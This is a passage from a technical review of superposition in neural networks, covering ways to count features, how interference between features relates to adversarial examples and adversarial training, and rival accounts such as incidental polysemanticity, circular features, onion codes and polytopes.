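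Dimensions per feature, which Elhage and colleagues plotted for equal features, depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight would make the number of features appear to quadruple. The participation ratio, which Guo and colleagues used to count represented features, doesn't depend on that scale. It equals the number of nonzero directions when those directions all have the same length.

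The share of features counted as having long vectors depends on the length cutoff. In the networks that Liu and colleagues pushed into strong superposition, the lengths fell into two groups on either side of 1. A cutoff of 1/2 would count nearly all of these features, but a cutoff of 1 counts only about m²/(2n) of them, where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features. With 10,240 features in 64 dimensions, that is a fifth.

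Shi and colleagues call the number of recoverable features per dimension the packing degree. This measure follows the definition of superposition most closely. In the example, a decoder can multiply the weak fourth reading by 2.5, so all four features count as recoverable if they are rare enough. But no linear decoder can account for 95% of the variance of any of the four, so the packing degree is zero with a linear decoder.

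### Counting features through a sparse autoencoder

All of these measures except the last require known features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues proposed one that needs only a layer's activations and a sparse autoencoder trained on them. Over many inputs, they add up the activations of each dictionary entry i and divide by the total for all entries, which gives its share pᵢ. The number of effective features, F, is then

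F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If 50 entries have equal shares and the rest are never active, F is 50. Rare and weak entries add less to F than common and strong ones. The measure of superposition is ψ = F/m, and a value above 1 counts as superposition.

Suppose an autoencoder finds the four directions in the example exactly. Its activations are then proportional to the lengths of the directions, so the shares are 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.12. This gives F = 3.8 and ψ = 1.9.

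F measures how evenly the activity is spread over the dictionary, which is only indirectly related to overlap. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this isn't literally true. If feature 3 becomes ten times as common as the others, F falls to 2.0 and ψ to 1.0, which would mean no superposition. Yet the directions overlap exactly as before, and four independent features still need four dimensions to avoid interference.

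To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons at different levels of sparsity, then trained an autoencoder with 40 entries on each. The values from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with those calculated from the toy models' own weights. When they applied the sum of squared weights to the autoencoders, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, where the correct values were 1 to 4. A high correlation shows that the entropy measure ranks networks correctly, but not that its absolute counts are right, and they recommend using it only for comparisons.

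The measure gave plausible results on several trained networks:

- Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, reduced F by up to half. This may be because each feature then needs backup neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.
- Small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences never rose above ψ = 1. When the researchers squeezed them into fewer dimensions than that, their accuracy collapsed. Features in these tasks are active on most inputs, so superposition should not work.
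- In a network learning modular addition, F dropped sharply when the network stopped memorising examples and began to generalise.
- In an early layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active at least once. The paper gives F as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, or about 11 or 20 features per dimension.

Errors in the dictionary cause errors in the feature count F. Splitting a feature into several entries raises F, and merging features lowers it. For the layer with one neuron for each of ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of all 100 combinations would give ψ = 5, although the 20 underlying features don't overlap at all. The training settings also affect F. On a task with a limited number of meaningful features, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty λ was at least 0.1. At 0.01 it kept rising, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features.

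### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, though the correct answer is the same. Changing each pixel of a photograph of a truck by an amount too small to see can make a classifier label it a car. Such examples exist for essentially all neural networks, and those made for one network often cause errors in others.

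In the ReLU output model, the reading for feature 1 is the inner product of the input with the first row of WᵀW. That row is (1, 0, 0, …) if feature 1 has a dimension of its own, but more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …) in superposition. With superposition, changing any other feature therefore shifts the reading slightly.

Suppose 10,000 features share 100 dimensions, so that a typical overlap has a size of about 0.08. An attacker shifts every feature by only 0.001, upwards if it overlaps positively with feature 1 and downwards if it overlaps negatively. The effects all add up:

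10,000 × 0.001 × 0.08 = 0.8

The whole perturbation has a length of only 0.1, so if the directions were perpendicular, it could change the reading by at most 0.1. Ordinary inputs almost never contain such a combination, so the network could work well on them without suppressing its effect.

The largest change in a reading is the length of the perturbation times the length of the row. If the directions have length 1 and are spread evenly, the squared length of a row is n/m, the number of features per dimension. For a perturbation of a given length, the largest squared change in a reading therefore grows in proportion to n/m.

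Elhage and colleagues tested this with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Attacks that followed the gradient worked badly on very sparse data, because most ReLUs output zero and a small change has no effect on them. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature's reading and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were reluctant to conclude anything about real networks, because adversarial examples already had convincing explanations that did not involve superposition.

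### The best attack on a linear classifier

In the toy model, the attack damages a reconstruction. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to classification, treating each class as a feature. Each input contains separate evidence for each of n classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The linear network computes h = Vx in m dimensions, where m is less than n, and gives class c the score w_c·h.

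To turn an answer of class a into class b, a perturbation δ has to raise the score of b relative to that of a. The difference between the two scores changes by

(w_b − w_a)·Vδ

For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when δ is proportional to Vᵀ(w_b − w_a). The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how far that class's direction vᵢ points along the difference between the two readout directions.

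For example, let classes 1 and 2 lie along the two axes of a plane, with each class's readout direction equal to its own vᵢ. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 is then a step along (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (0.71, 0.71), this step leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 points along (0.71, −0.71), the step changes that evidence by −1.41, more than it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2, and the attack looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the directions.

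The researchers compared this formula with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss and then shrinks the perturbation back to the permitted size. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, while random directions averaged zero. Some agreement is expected, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two scores is the formula itself. Adding a ReLU and biases to the output left the cosine at 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger networks.

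The formula also explains when an attack on one network works on another. Vᵀ(w_b − w_a) contains only inner products, so rotating all the directions together leaves the best attack unchanged. Two networks whose class arrangements differ only by a rotation are therefore vulnerable to the same attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions, varying which classes had evidence on the same inputs. When the classes were independent, each training run produced its own arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. When classes came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, nearly every run produced the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

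When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave the classes perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Changing its answer required giving another class more evidence, which also changed the correct answer.

Representing more classes in the same number of dimensions made attacks more effective. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. At four classes per dimension, the wider network was about three times as accurate under attack, so the number of features per dimension does not determine vulnerability by itself.

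### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on small photographs and inserted a narrow layer just before the classification step. For each attack, they calculated how the overlaps between readout directions should affect each class's score, and compared this with how the pixel changes actually changed it. They left out the original class and the target class because including them would have inflated the agreement.

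On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. A transformer without a narrow layer showed the same effect when strong weight decay confined its activations to fewer directions. As the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

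These results show that overlaps in the last layer shape an attack's side effects on other classes. (Some of the correlation in the narrowest layers is unavoidable. In a plane, a push away from one class and towards another leaves little freedom in how the remaining scores change.) But they do not show that the overlaps make the classifier vulnerable. When each pixel could change by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels, the ten-class transformers scored:

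| Dimensions | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With ten dimensions for ten classes, the simple linear network could not be fooled. In this experiment, the attack with ten dimensions still turned about 85% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 80% in two dimensions. The researchers note that robustness to blur and other ordinary damage improved along with normal accuracy, so they reject the idea that narrow layers are simply weaker. But the table also counts against their own explanation, at least for the last layer. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment did not measure it.

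It is also uncertain whether attacks transfer between real classifiers because the classifiers arrange the classes similarly in their last layer. Transformers trained from scratch did arrange them similarly in every run, with "cat" near "dog", for example. But when the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images, it reached nearly perfect accuracy and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. If a shared arrangement were the main reason that attacks transfer, they should transfer poorly between classifiers trained this way.

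### Does training for robustness reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs, paired with the correct answers, to the training data. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly and found that it reduced superposition in the toy model. However, eliminating it completely required attacks with 80% of the input's length.

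In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained ReLU output models with 100 features and 20 dimensions at 30 levels of sparsity. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped markedly where the features formed antipodal pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity, and it roughly halved the average interference in the pair of networks they examined closely. The adversarially trained networks were often harder to fool than their level of superposition suggested. This and the dip imply that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many are represented.

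For evidence from a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They measured superposition by how well a sparse autoencoder could rebuild the activations with 8, 16 or 32 active entries. The error was smaller for more robust classifiers, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the error could also be smaller because fewer features are active on each input. Suppose every feature in two layers has its own neuron, and each input activates 20 features in one layer and 8 in the other. An autoencoder with 8 active entries can rebuild the second layer perfectly but not the first, although neither layer has any superposition.

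Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries than normal ones. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by slightly changing many features at once. But the autoencoder had been trained on normal images, so it may have needed more entries to describe unusual activations.

Bereska and colleagues tested the same prediction with their entropy-based feature count, F, and found that adversarial training could raise or lower it. They varied the difficulty of the task and the size of the network, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. F rose to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in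 the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. They concluded that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some.

The two findings on ResNet-18 may be compatible. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so the same network is more crowded on ImageNet. On this account, the number of features should decrease there.

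The two studies also measured different things. In the four-feature example, F is 3.8 when all the features are equally common and 2.0 when one of them dominates, even though the directions are the same. Adversarial training could therefore raise F just by making a network use its features more evenly. Bereska and colleagues also report the changes relative to the same network without adversarial training. If a wide network starts with far fewer effective features than neurons, F can double while ψ stays below 1, which means no superposition by their measure. The scale of the activations is another possible cause, because doubling every activation has the same effect on an autoencoder as halving λ, which can increase splitting. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training their autoencoders, which reduces this problem.

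So the rise in F is good evidence against a simple rule that robust networks have fewer features. It is weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes vulnerability, because F does not measure interference. The attack formula depends on the inner products between particular directions, and a network could represent more features while moving the directions of those that affect its answer further apart.

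### Useful patterns that are easy to disturb

The best-known rival explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019), is that images contain patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy relies on them. On this view, the weakness comes from the data, and attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

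Their main evidence is an experiment with wrong labels. They altered images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. For instance, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat" after adding an invisible perturbation towards "cat". The new network still did well on ordinary images with correct labels, so it must have learned patterns from the perturbations that are also present in images of real cats.

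This result seems to count against superposition, since a new network would learn nothing about cats from a perturbation that only exploited accidental overlaps. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks consist of combinations of features that are useful in themselves. The attack formula partly supports them, because the best attack towards "cat" also slightly increases the evidence for "cat", and a new network could learn from that increase. However, the fragile-pattern account explains this experiment more directly, because it doesn't need this extra step.

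Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and suggest that whether a pattern is fragile depends on how the network represents it. The same pattern could be easy to exploit if its direction overlaps with those that decide the answer, but safe if it is perpendicular to them. The two explanations differ most clearly for a network with a separate dimension for every feature. That network would still be easy to fool if fragile patterns in the data are the cause, but not if interference is the only cause. Gorton and Lewis could run this comparison only in toy models, because they had no way to control superposition directly in a real network.

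## The argument that real networks use superposition, and its alternatives

Since nobody has a full count of the features in a trained network, researchers partly infer superposition from what a network would gain by it. Step by step, the argument is:

- A network can lower its loss by representing far more features than it has dimensions.
- Each feature is a single direction in activation space.
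- Features are sparse.
- Nonlinearities can filter out most of the interference.
- Trained networks therefore use superposition, and polysemantic neurons are a sign of it.

The toy models support the claims that networks benefit from superposition when features are rare and can filter out the resulting interference. They also show that ordinary training can find overlapping arrangements. It is less certain that features in natural data are sparse enough for superposition, because most measurements come from methods that favour sparse answers. The most disputed parts of the argument are the step from polysemantic neurons to superposition, the claim that features are single directions, and an unstated assumption that each network has a definite list of features.

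### Sharing a neuron by accident

A network can put unrelated features on one neuron even when it has enough neurons for all of them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Their network resembles the ReLU output model without a bias, so its output is ReLU(WᵀWx). But it has at least as many neurons as features, and exactly one feature is active on each input, with value 1. Training minimises

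L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁]

The first two terms are feature benefit and interference. The last is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations when feature i is active. This term penalises spreading a feature over many neurons.

At the start of training, each feature has small random weights on all m neurons. If one ignores interference and constant factors, the size of feature i's weight on neuron a changes at the rate

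(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wₐᵢ| − λ

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for every weight. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the vector's length approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until the feature is left with one neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

Two given features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one of the two weights shrinks away. If they have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the interference, so nothing separates the features and the neuron ends up with both. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

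n²/4m

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. A network would need more than 16,000 neurons, or about 64 per feature, to bring the expected number below one.

These shared features are antipodal pairs, and a decoder can recover both features in a pair, so they meet the two-part definition of superposition. However, a shortage of dimensions did not cause the sharing. The experiment therefore shows that polysemantic neurons can occur even when a network does not have more features than dimensions, though the main case of interest is a network that does.

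The result also depends on features never occurring together. If two features on one neuron were sometimes both active, they would cancel, and training would tend to move one of them to an idle neuron. Lecomte and colleagues think it is realistic that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but the experiment didn't vary how often they do. They found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues report observing it in trained models as well as in simplified ones.

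A neuron can also look polysemantic for other reasons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list feature directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotated code, and redundancy that networks develop to cope with training noise such as dropout. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that in language models, a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may simply detect the word "bank". Earlier studies of polysemantic neurons did not check for this. Human judgement is another source of error. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the inputs that most strongly activated random directions about as often as in those for real neurons.

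Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model, so polysemantic neurons add little to the case for superposition.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some properties are hard to describe with a single number. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature's value to be a short list of numbers. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. If latitude and longitude are independent, they count as two features. "Breed of dog" reduces to separate breeds, because a dog is only one of them. Position on a circle can't be split in either way. The horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one to within two possible values, so the two are far from independent. They are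 also active together at most points, because neither is zero there.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. They then tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers then replaced the position on the weekday circle in Mistral's early layers with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. This moved the model towards the new answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so having the circle does not imply being able to calculate with it.

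Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis to include such features:

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here each fᵢ is a short vector, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in a low-dimensional subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and there are far more of them than the layer has dimensions. If every fᵢ is a single number, this is the original hypothesis. Finding multi-dimensional features therefore extends the superposition hypothesis and refutes only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

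Even the weekday circle is a doubtful example. If the activations lay at seven exact points, the distance from a line through any two of them would be zero on those two days and nonzero on the other five, so the strict definition would count the feature as reducible. Engels and colleagues used graded scores instead, and noted that a circle with meaningful points between the days would score better. They saw signs of such points in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

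More extensive tests by Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, suggest otherwise. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and adding an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation along the circle towards the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while pushing it in a direction off the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The gaps between the days were also empty across tens of thousands of excerpts from web text.

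They also measured how sensitive later layers were to small changes at each point on the circle. Sensitivity was lowest near the seven days and rose between them, so moving steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the output in steps. Part of this effect came from the model's outputs for weekday names, which are discrete, but a weaker version remained after the researchers removed those outputs.

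Seven discrete states fit the original hypothesis better than a continuous circle does. They could be seven one-dimensional features whose directions form a circle because of how the days occur together, as happened with months in the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues. The interventions on Mistral 7B show that the model uses the plane containing the circle, but they don't rule this out, because a model that only distinguished seven regions of that plane would respond in much the same way.

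A quantity with many closely spaced values is a better candidate for a continuous feature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting characters. The model represents the count as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. If it represented the count as the length of a vector in a single direction, the vectors for 80 and 81 characters would differ in length by only about 1% and would be hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take as many dimensions as there are counts. The curve is a compromise between these two schemes, giving neighbouring counts similar directions and distant counts different ones.

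The curve still fits the formula of Engels and colleagues, so it too extends the hypothesis. But it makes features harder to count. A sparse autoencoder divides the curve into segments and gives each its own direction. A larger dictionary can use shorter segments, so we learn little about the model by counting them.

### A code that uses size instead of direction

The clearest counterexample to the claim that every feature has its own direction comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained these networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 types, and repeat them in order. Larger networks stored each position in its own subspace. The smallest, with 48 or 64 hidden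 units, gave a token roughly the same direction in every position and encoded the position in the magnitude along that direction.

In simplified form, the sequence A, B, C becomes

h = A + 0.1B + 0.01C

The network's output layer outputs A first because A is by far the largest part of the hidden vector. The network then receives A as its next input and uses it to remove A from the vector, which leaves B as the largest part, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time. It needs only 30 distinguishable directions, while a separate direction for every combination of token and position would need nearly 300.

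The researchers tested this account by trying to change one token in the stored sequence. Swapping the linear subspace for that token's position never produced the right output in networks with 64 hidden units, but always did in networks with 1,024. In the 64-unit networks, subtracting the old token's vector and adding the new one's, both scaled for the position, worked 87% of the time. Ordinary probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed on these networks, whereas a probe that read and removed the tokens one by one was almost perfect.

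This refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, under which every feature has its own direction. It conflicts less with superposition. "B in second place" contributes 0.1B to the sum, and "B in third place" contributes 0.01B. The hidden vector is still approximately a weighted sum, and a suitable decoder can recover the parts, so the code meets the two-part definition in an extreme form. But it contradicts the practical assumption that one can read or steer each feature separately along its own direction.

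It is unknown how often larger models use such codes. The code suits a task in which the network retrieves items in a fixed order, and it needs high numerical precision for long sequences. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since transformers also store a lot in a limited space, but the researchers did not test this.

### When a larger activation means something else

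In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues point out that scaling an activation can change its meaning in a network with ReLUs. This shouldn't happen if a feature's direction gives its meaning and its length gives its strength. Suppose an activation of size t feeds two later neurons that output ReLU(t) and ReLU(2t − 3). The outputs are (1, 0) at t = 1 and (3, 3) at t = 3, so the direction changes in the later layer even though it stays the same in the earlier one. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, an image classifier began to label it a cheetah.

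"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes describing activation space by regions instead of directions. Each ReLU neuron divides the space into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, the boundaries cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Each polytope corresponds to one set of active neurons, so within it the later layers act as a single linear map plus a constant. In the paper's experiments, polytopes could separate meanings that shared a direction, and boundaries were denser where meanings changed.

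The polytope description is exact for ReLU networks, but the number of polytopes is enormous, so researchers would have to group them before interpreting them. Black and colleagues accept that some directions carry a clear meaning, and they don't propose abandoning directions. They argue that a direction has a stable meaning only over a certain range of activations, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. The toy models already have this limitation, since a negative bias erases weak values.

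Superposition concerns how a layer stores features, while polytopes describe how later layers respond to what it stores. Gupta and colleagues' sensitivity map is a practical example of the second description because it shows seven stable regions without assuming that each is a direction.

### Whether there is a list of features to count

All of this affects what counts as a feature. Weekdays alone give several answers:

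| Definition of a feature | Features for the weekdays |
|---|---|
| A property that a researcher names and a decoder can recover | 7, or more if "weekend" counts |
| An irreducible function of the input, if the circle is continuous | 1, with two dimensions |
| An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | Depends on the size of the dictionary |

Whether there is superposition can depend on how features are counted. Seven features in a plane outnumber the dimensions by 3.5 to 1, whereas a single two-dimensional feature uses exactly the two dimensions it needs. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would give a neuron to. That definition doesn't help much, because it depends on a network that nobody has trained.

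Lewis Smith makes a more general criticism in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He questions the strong claim that directions are enough to explain everything a network does. An older example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how this claim could fail. A programmer says that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This describes the program's play accurately, but nothing inside the program represents that rule. The habit results from many parts working together. A complete list of a network's features might likewise omit some of its most important habits.

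Defenders of superposition can accept much of this. Shi and colleagues point out that a claim that particular features are in superposition requires only those features to be directions. In a 2024 note, Chris Olah distinguished the claim that representations are linear from the claim that features are one-dimensional, and argued that the first matters much more. He thought circular features would require a modest change to the theory, while a code that wasn't mathematically linear would reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret weights. These replies defend superposition as an account of some features, but not the stronger hope that a large enough dictionary would explain everything a network does.

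Jake Mendel raised a different problem in 2024. The original hypothesis requires only that feature directions overlap little, so swapping the directions of "Tuesday" and "cheese" would make no difference. But in the directions that autoencoders find, related features cluster together and weekdays are in order. Mendel argued that this arrangement probably matters to the network's computation and that superposition doesn't explain it.

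The later work of Prieto and colleagues on correlated features partly answers Mendel's argument by explaining much of the arrangement of features within a broader theory of superposition. However, the circles in their modular-addition network support Mendel, because they came from the calculation rather than from correlations. To predict such arrangements, a theory of how networks store features must also describe what the network computes.

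### Experiments that would separate the accounts

If polysemanticity is incidental, some neurons should go unused. With 256 features and 256 neurons, if 64 neurons hold two features each, about 64 others hold none. A layer short of dimensions would be unlikely to leave so many unused, so finding many polysemantic neurons and many unused ones in the same layer would suggest that the polysemanticity is incidental. If neurons were polysemantic only because the features are rotated relative to them, some set of perpendicular directions would separate all the features. No such set can exist if a decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

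Changing the size of one feature's contribution would test whether its direction alone determines its meaning. If it does, a smaller contribution should weaken the property without turning it into another. In an onion representation, shrinking "B in second place" by the right amount turns it into "B in third place". If polytopes matter, the effect should be proportional at first and then change abruptly when the activation crosses a polytope boundary.

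When a model represents values along a circle or curve, researchers can test whether ordinary inputs produce points between those values, and whether those points cause intermediate behaviour. The circle for weekdays did poorly on both tests. Applying the same tests to the curve for character counts would show whether it is one continuous feature or a series of separate ones.

Testing Mendel's claim requires a different experiment, because a meaningful arrangement could be a side effect of the data. One could freeze a model's early layers, shuffle which weekday occupies which point on the circle, and retrain the later layers on weekday arithmetic. If they learned it as quickly and as well as with the original order, the arrangement would contribute little to the calculation. If they did worse, the model would be using the order of the days to compute the answer.

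## Shared neurons: how they compute, and whether they can be read one at a time

Elhage and colleagues built two variants of the ReLU output model, with a ReLU on every hidden neuron, to study how features line up with neurons and how a layer computes something new.

### From one feature per neuron to several

One of these models still reconstructs its input:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Rotating the hidden vector would now change the output, so each entry of W can be interpreted on its own, as how strongly one feature drives one neuron. Elhage and colleagues used ten features, five neurons and importances of 0.75ⁱ. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the best, because such small networks were hard to train. On dense data, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons represented two or more, while others in the same network still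 represented one. Even then, each feature typically drove a particular set of neurons rather than all of them.

A serious weakness of the model is that copying values doesn't require a hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, so the neurons stay on and the layer is effectively linear. Without biases, a network with enough features approximates a linear layer by averaging over the features.

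The other model avoids this by computing absolute values, for which the ReLU is useful: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Features now range from −1 to 1, and the input and output weights are separate. With three features and six neurons, the network learned to use one neuron for the positive side of each feature and another for the negative side. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. But when Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons on 100 sparse features, the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 of them.

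At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for several secondary features. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features.

In one network, Elhage and colleagues traced how two features shared a neuron unequally. For example, suppose a neuron receives x₁ with weight 2 and x₂ with weight −½, and feeds output 1 with weight ½ and output 2 with weight 2. If only x₂ is active, at −1, the neuron's activation is ½. Output 2 gets the correct value of 1, and output 1 is wrong by ¼. If only x₁ is active, at 1, output 1 is correct, but output 2 gets 4 when it should get 0. Another neuron, which responds to positive x₁, subtracts at least 4 from output 2, and the output's ReLU removes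 any negative remainder. With equal weights, each feature would cause an error of 1 on the other, whereas the unequal weights leave one small error and one large error that the network can cancel.

### Computing every pair

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks by hand to find out how far neuron sharing can go in principle. The networks' task is to compute whether both features are active (the logical AND) for every pair of n on/off features. A single neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both features are 1. With a separate neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

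In their construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it comes on when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features a and b, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, every one of these neurons outputs at least 1. If a is active and b is not, one of these neurons comes on only if its subset contains another active feature.

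Suppose 10,000 neurons each connect to any given feature with probability 0.05. On average, 25 neurons then connect to both a and b. If three features are active, including a but not b, the reading for the pair averages 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. If the three include both a and b, it averages 1.05. A threshold of 0.5 would rarely give the wrong answer, and the network has a fiftieth as many neurons as there are pairs.

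Hänni and colleagues prove that if the number of active features, k, and the tolerance, ε, are fixed, a width of order (log n)⁸/ε² is enough to read every pair to within ε on every allowed input. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly like √n. These results describe very large n. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, which is more than the 5 × 10¹¹ needed to give each pair its own neuron. Smaller networks may do well in practice, as the example suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

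Random weights can work too. In a wide layer with normally distributed weights and no biases, one can detect whether two features are both present by adding the outputs of the neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracting the rest, with suitable scaling. A linear probe can therefore detect that a text is both French and about sport, even if the network never uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues think this may explain why probes on language models can read arbitrary logical combinations of properties.

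In a deep network, small reading errors could grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce these errors between computing steps, and conclude that a network of width m can simulate a logical circuit of width about m^1.5. Shi and colleagues note that this result has only a proof sketch. Small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affect its output, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence of error correction in a trained model.

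### Why computing takes more room than storing

A layer can store exponentially many on/off features if few are active at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that a network can compute far fewer, at least if the same architecture has to handle any task in a large family. In one such family, each task specifies an ordered list of n′ pairs of features, and the network must output the AND of each pair.

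The proof for networks that never make mistakes is a counting argument. The n′ outputs can come in n′! orders, each of which needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(n′!) bits, which is of order n′ log n′. With a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network holds only order m² bits. Its width must therefore be at least of order

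√(n′ log n′)

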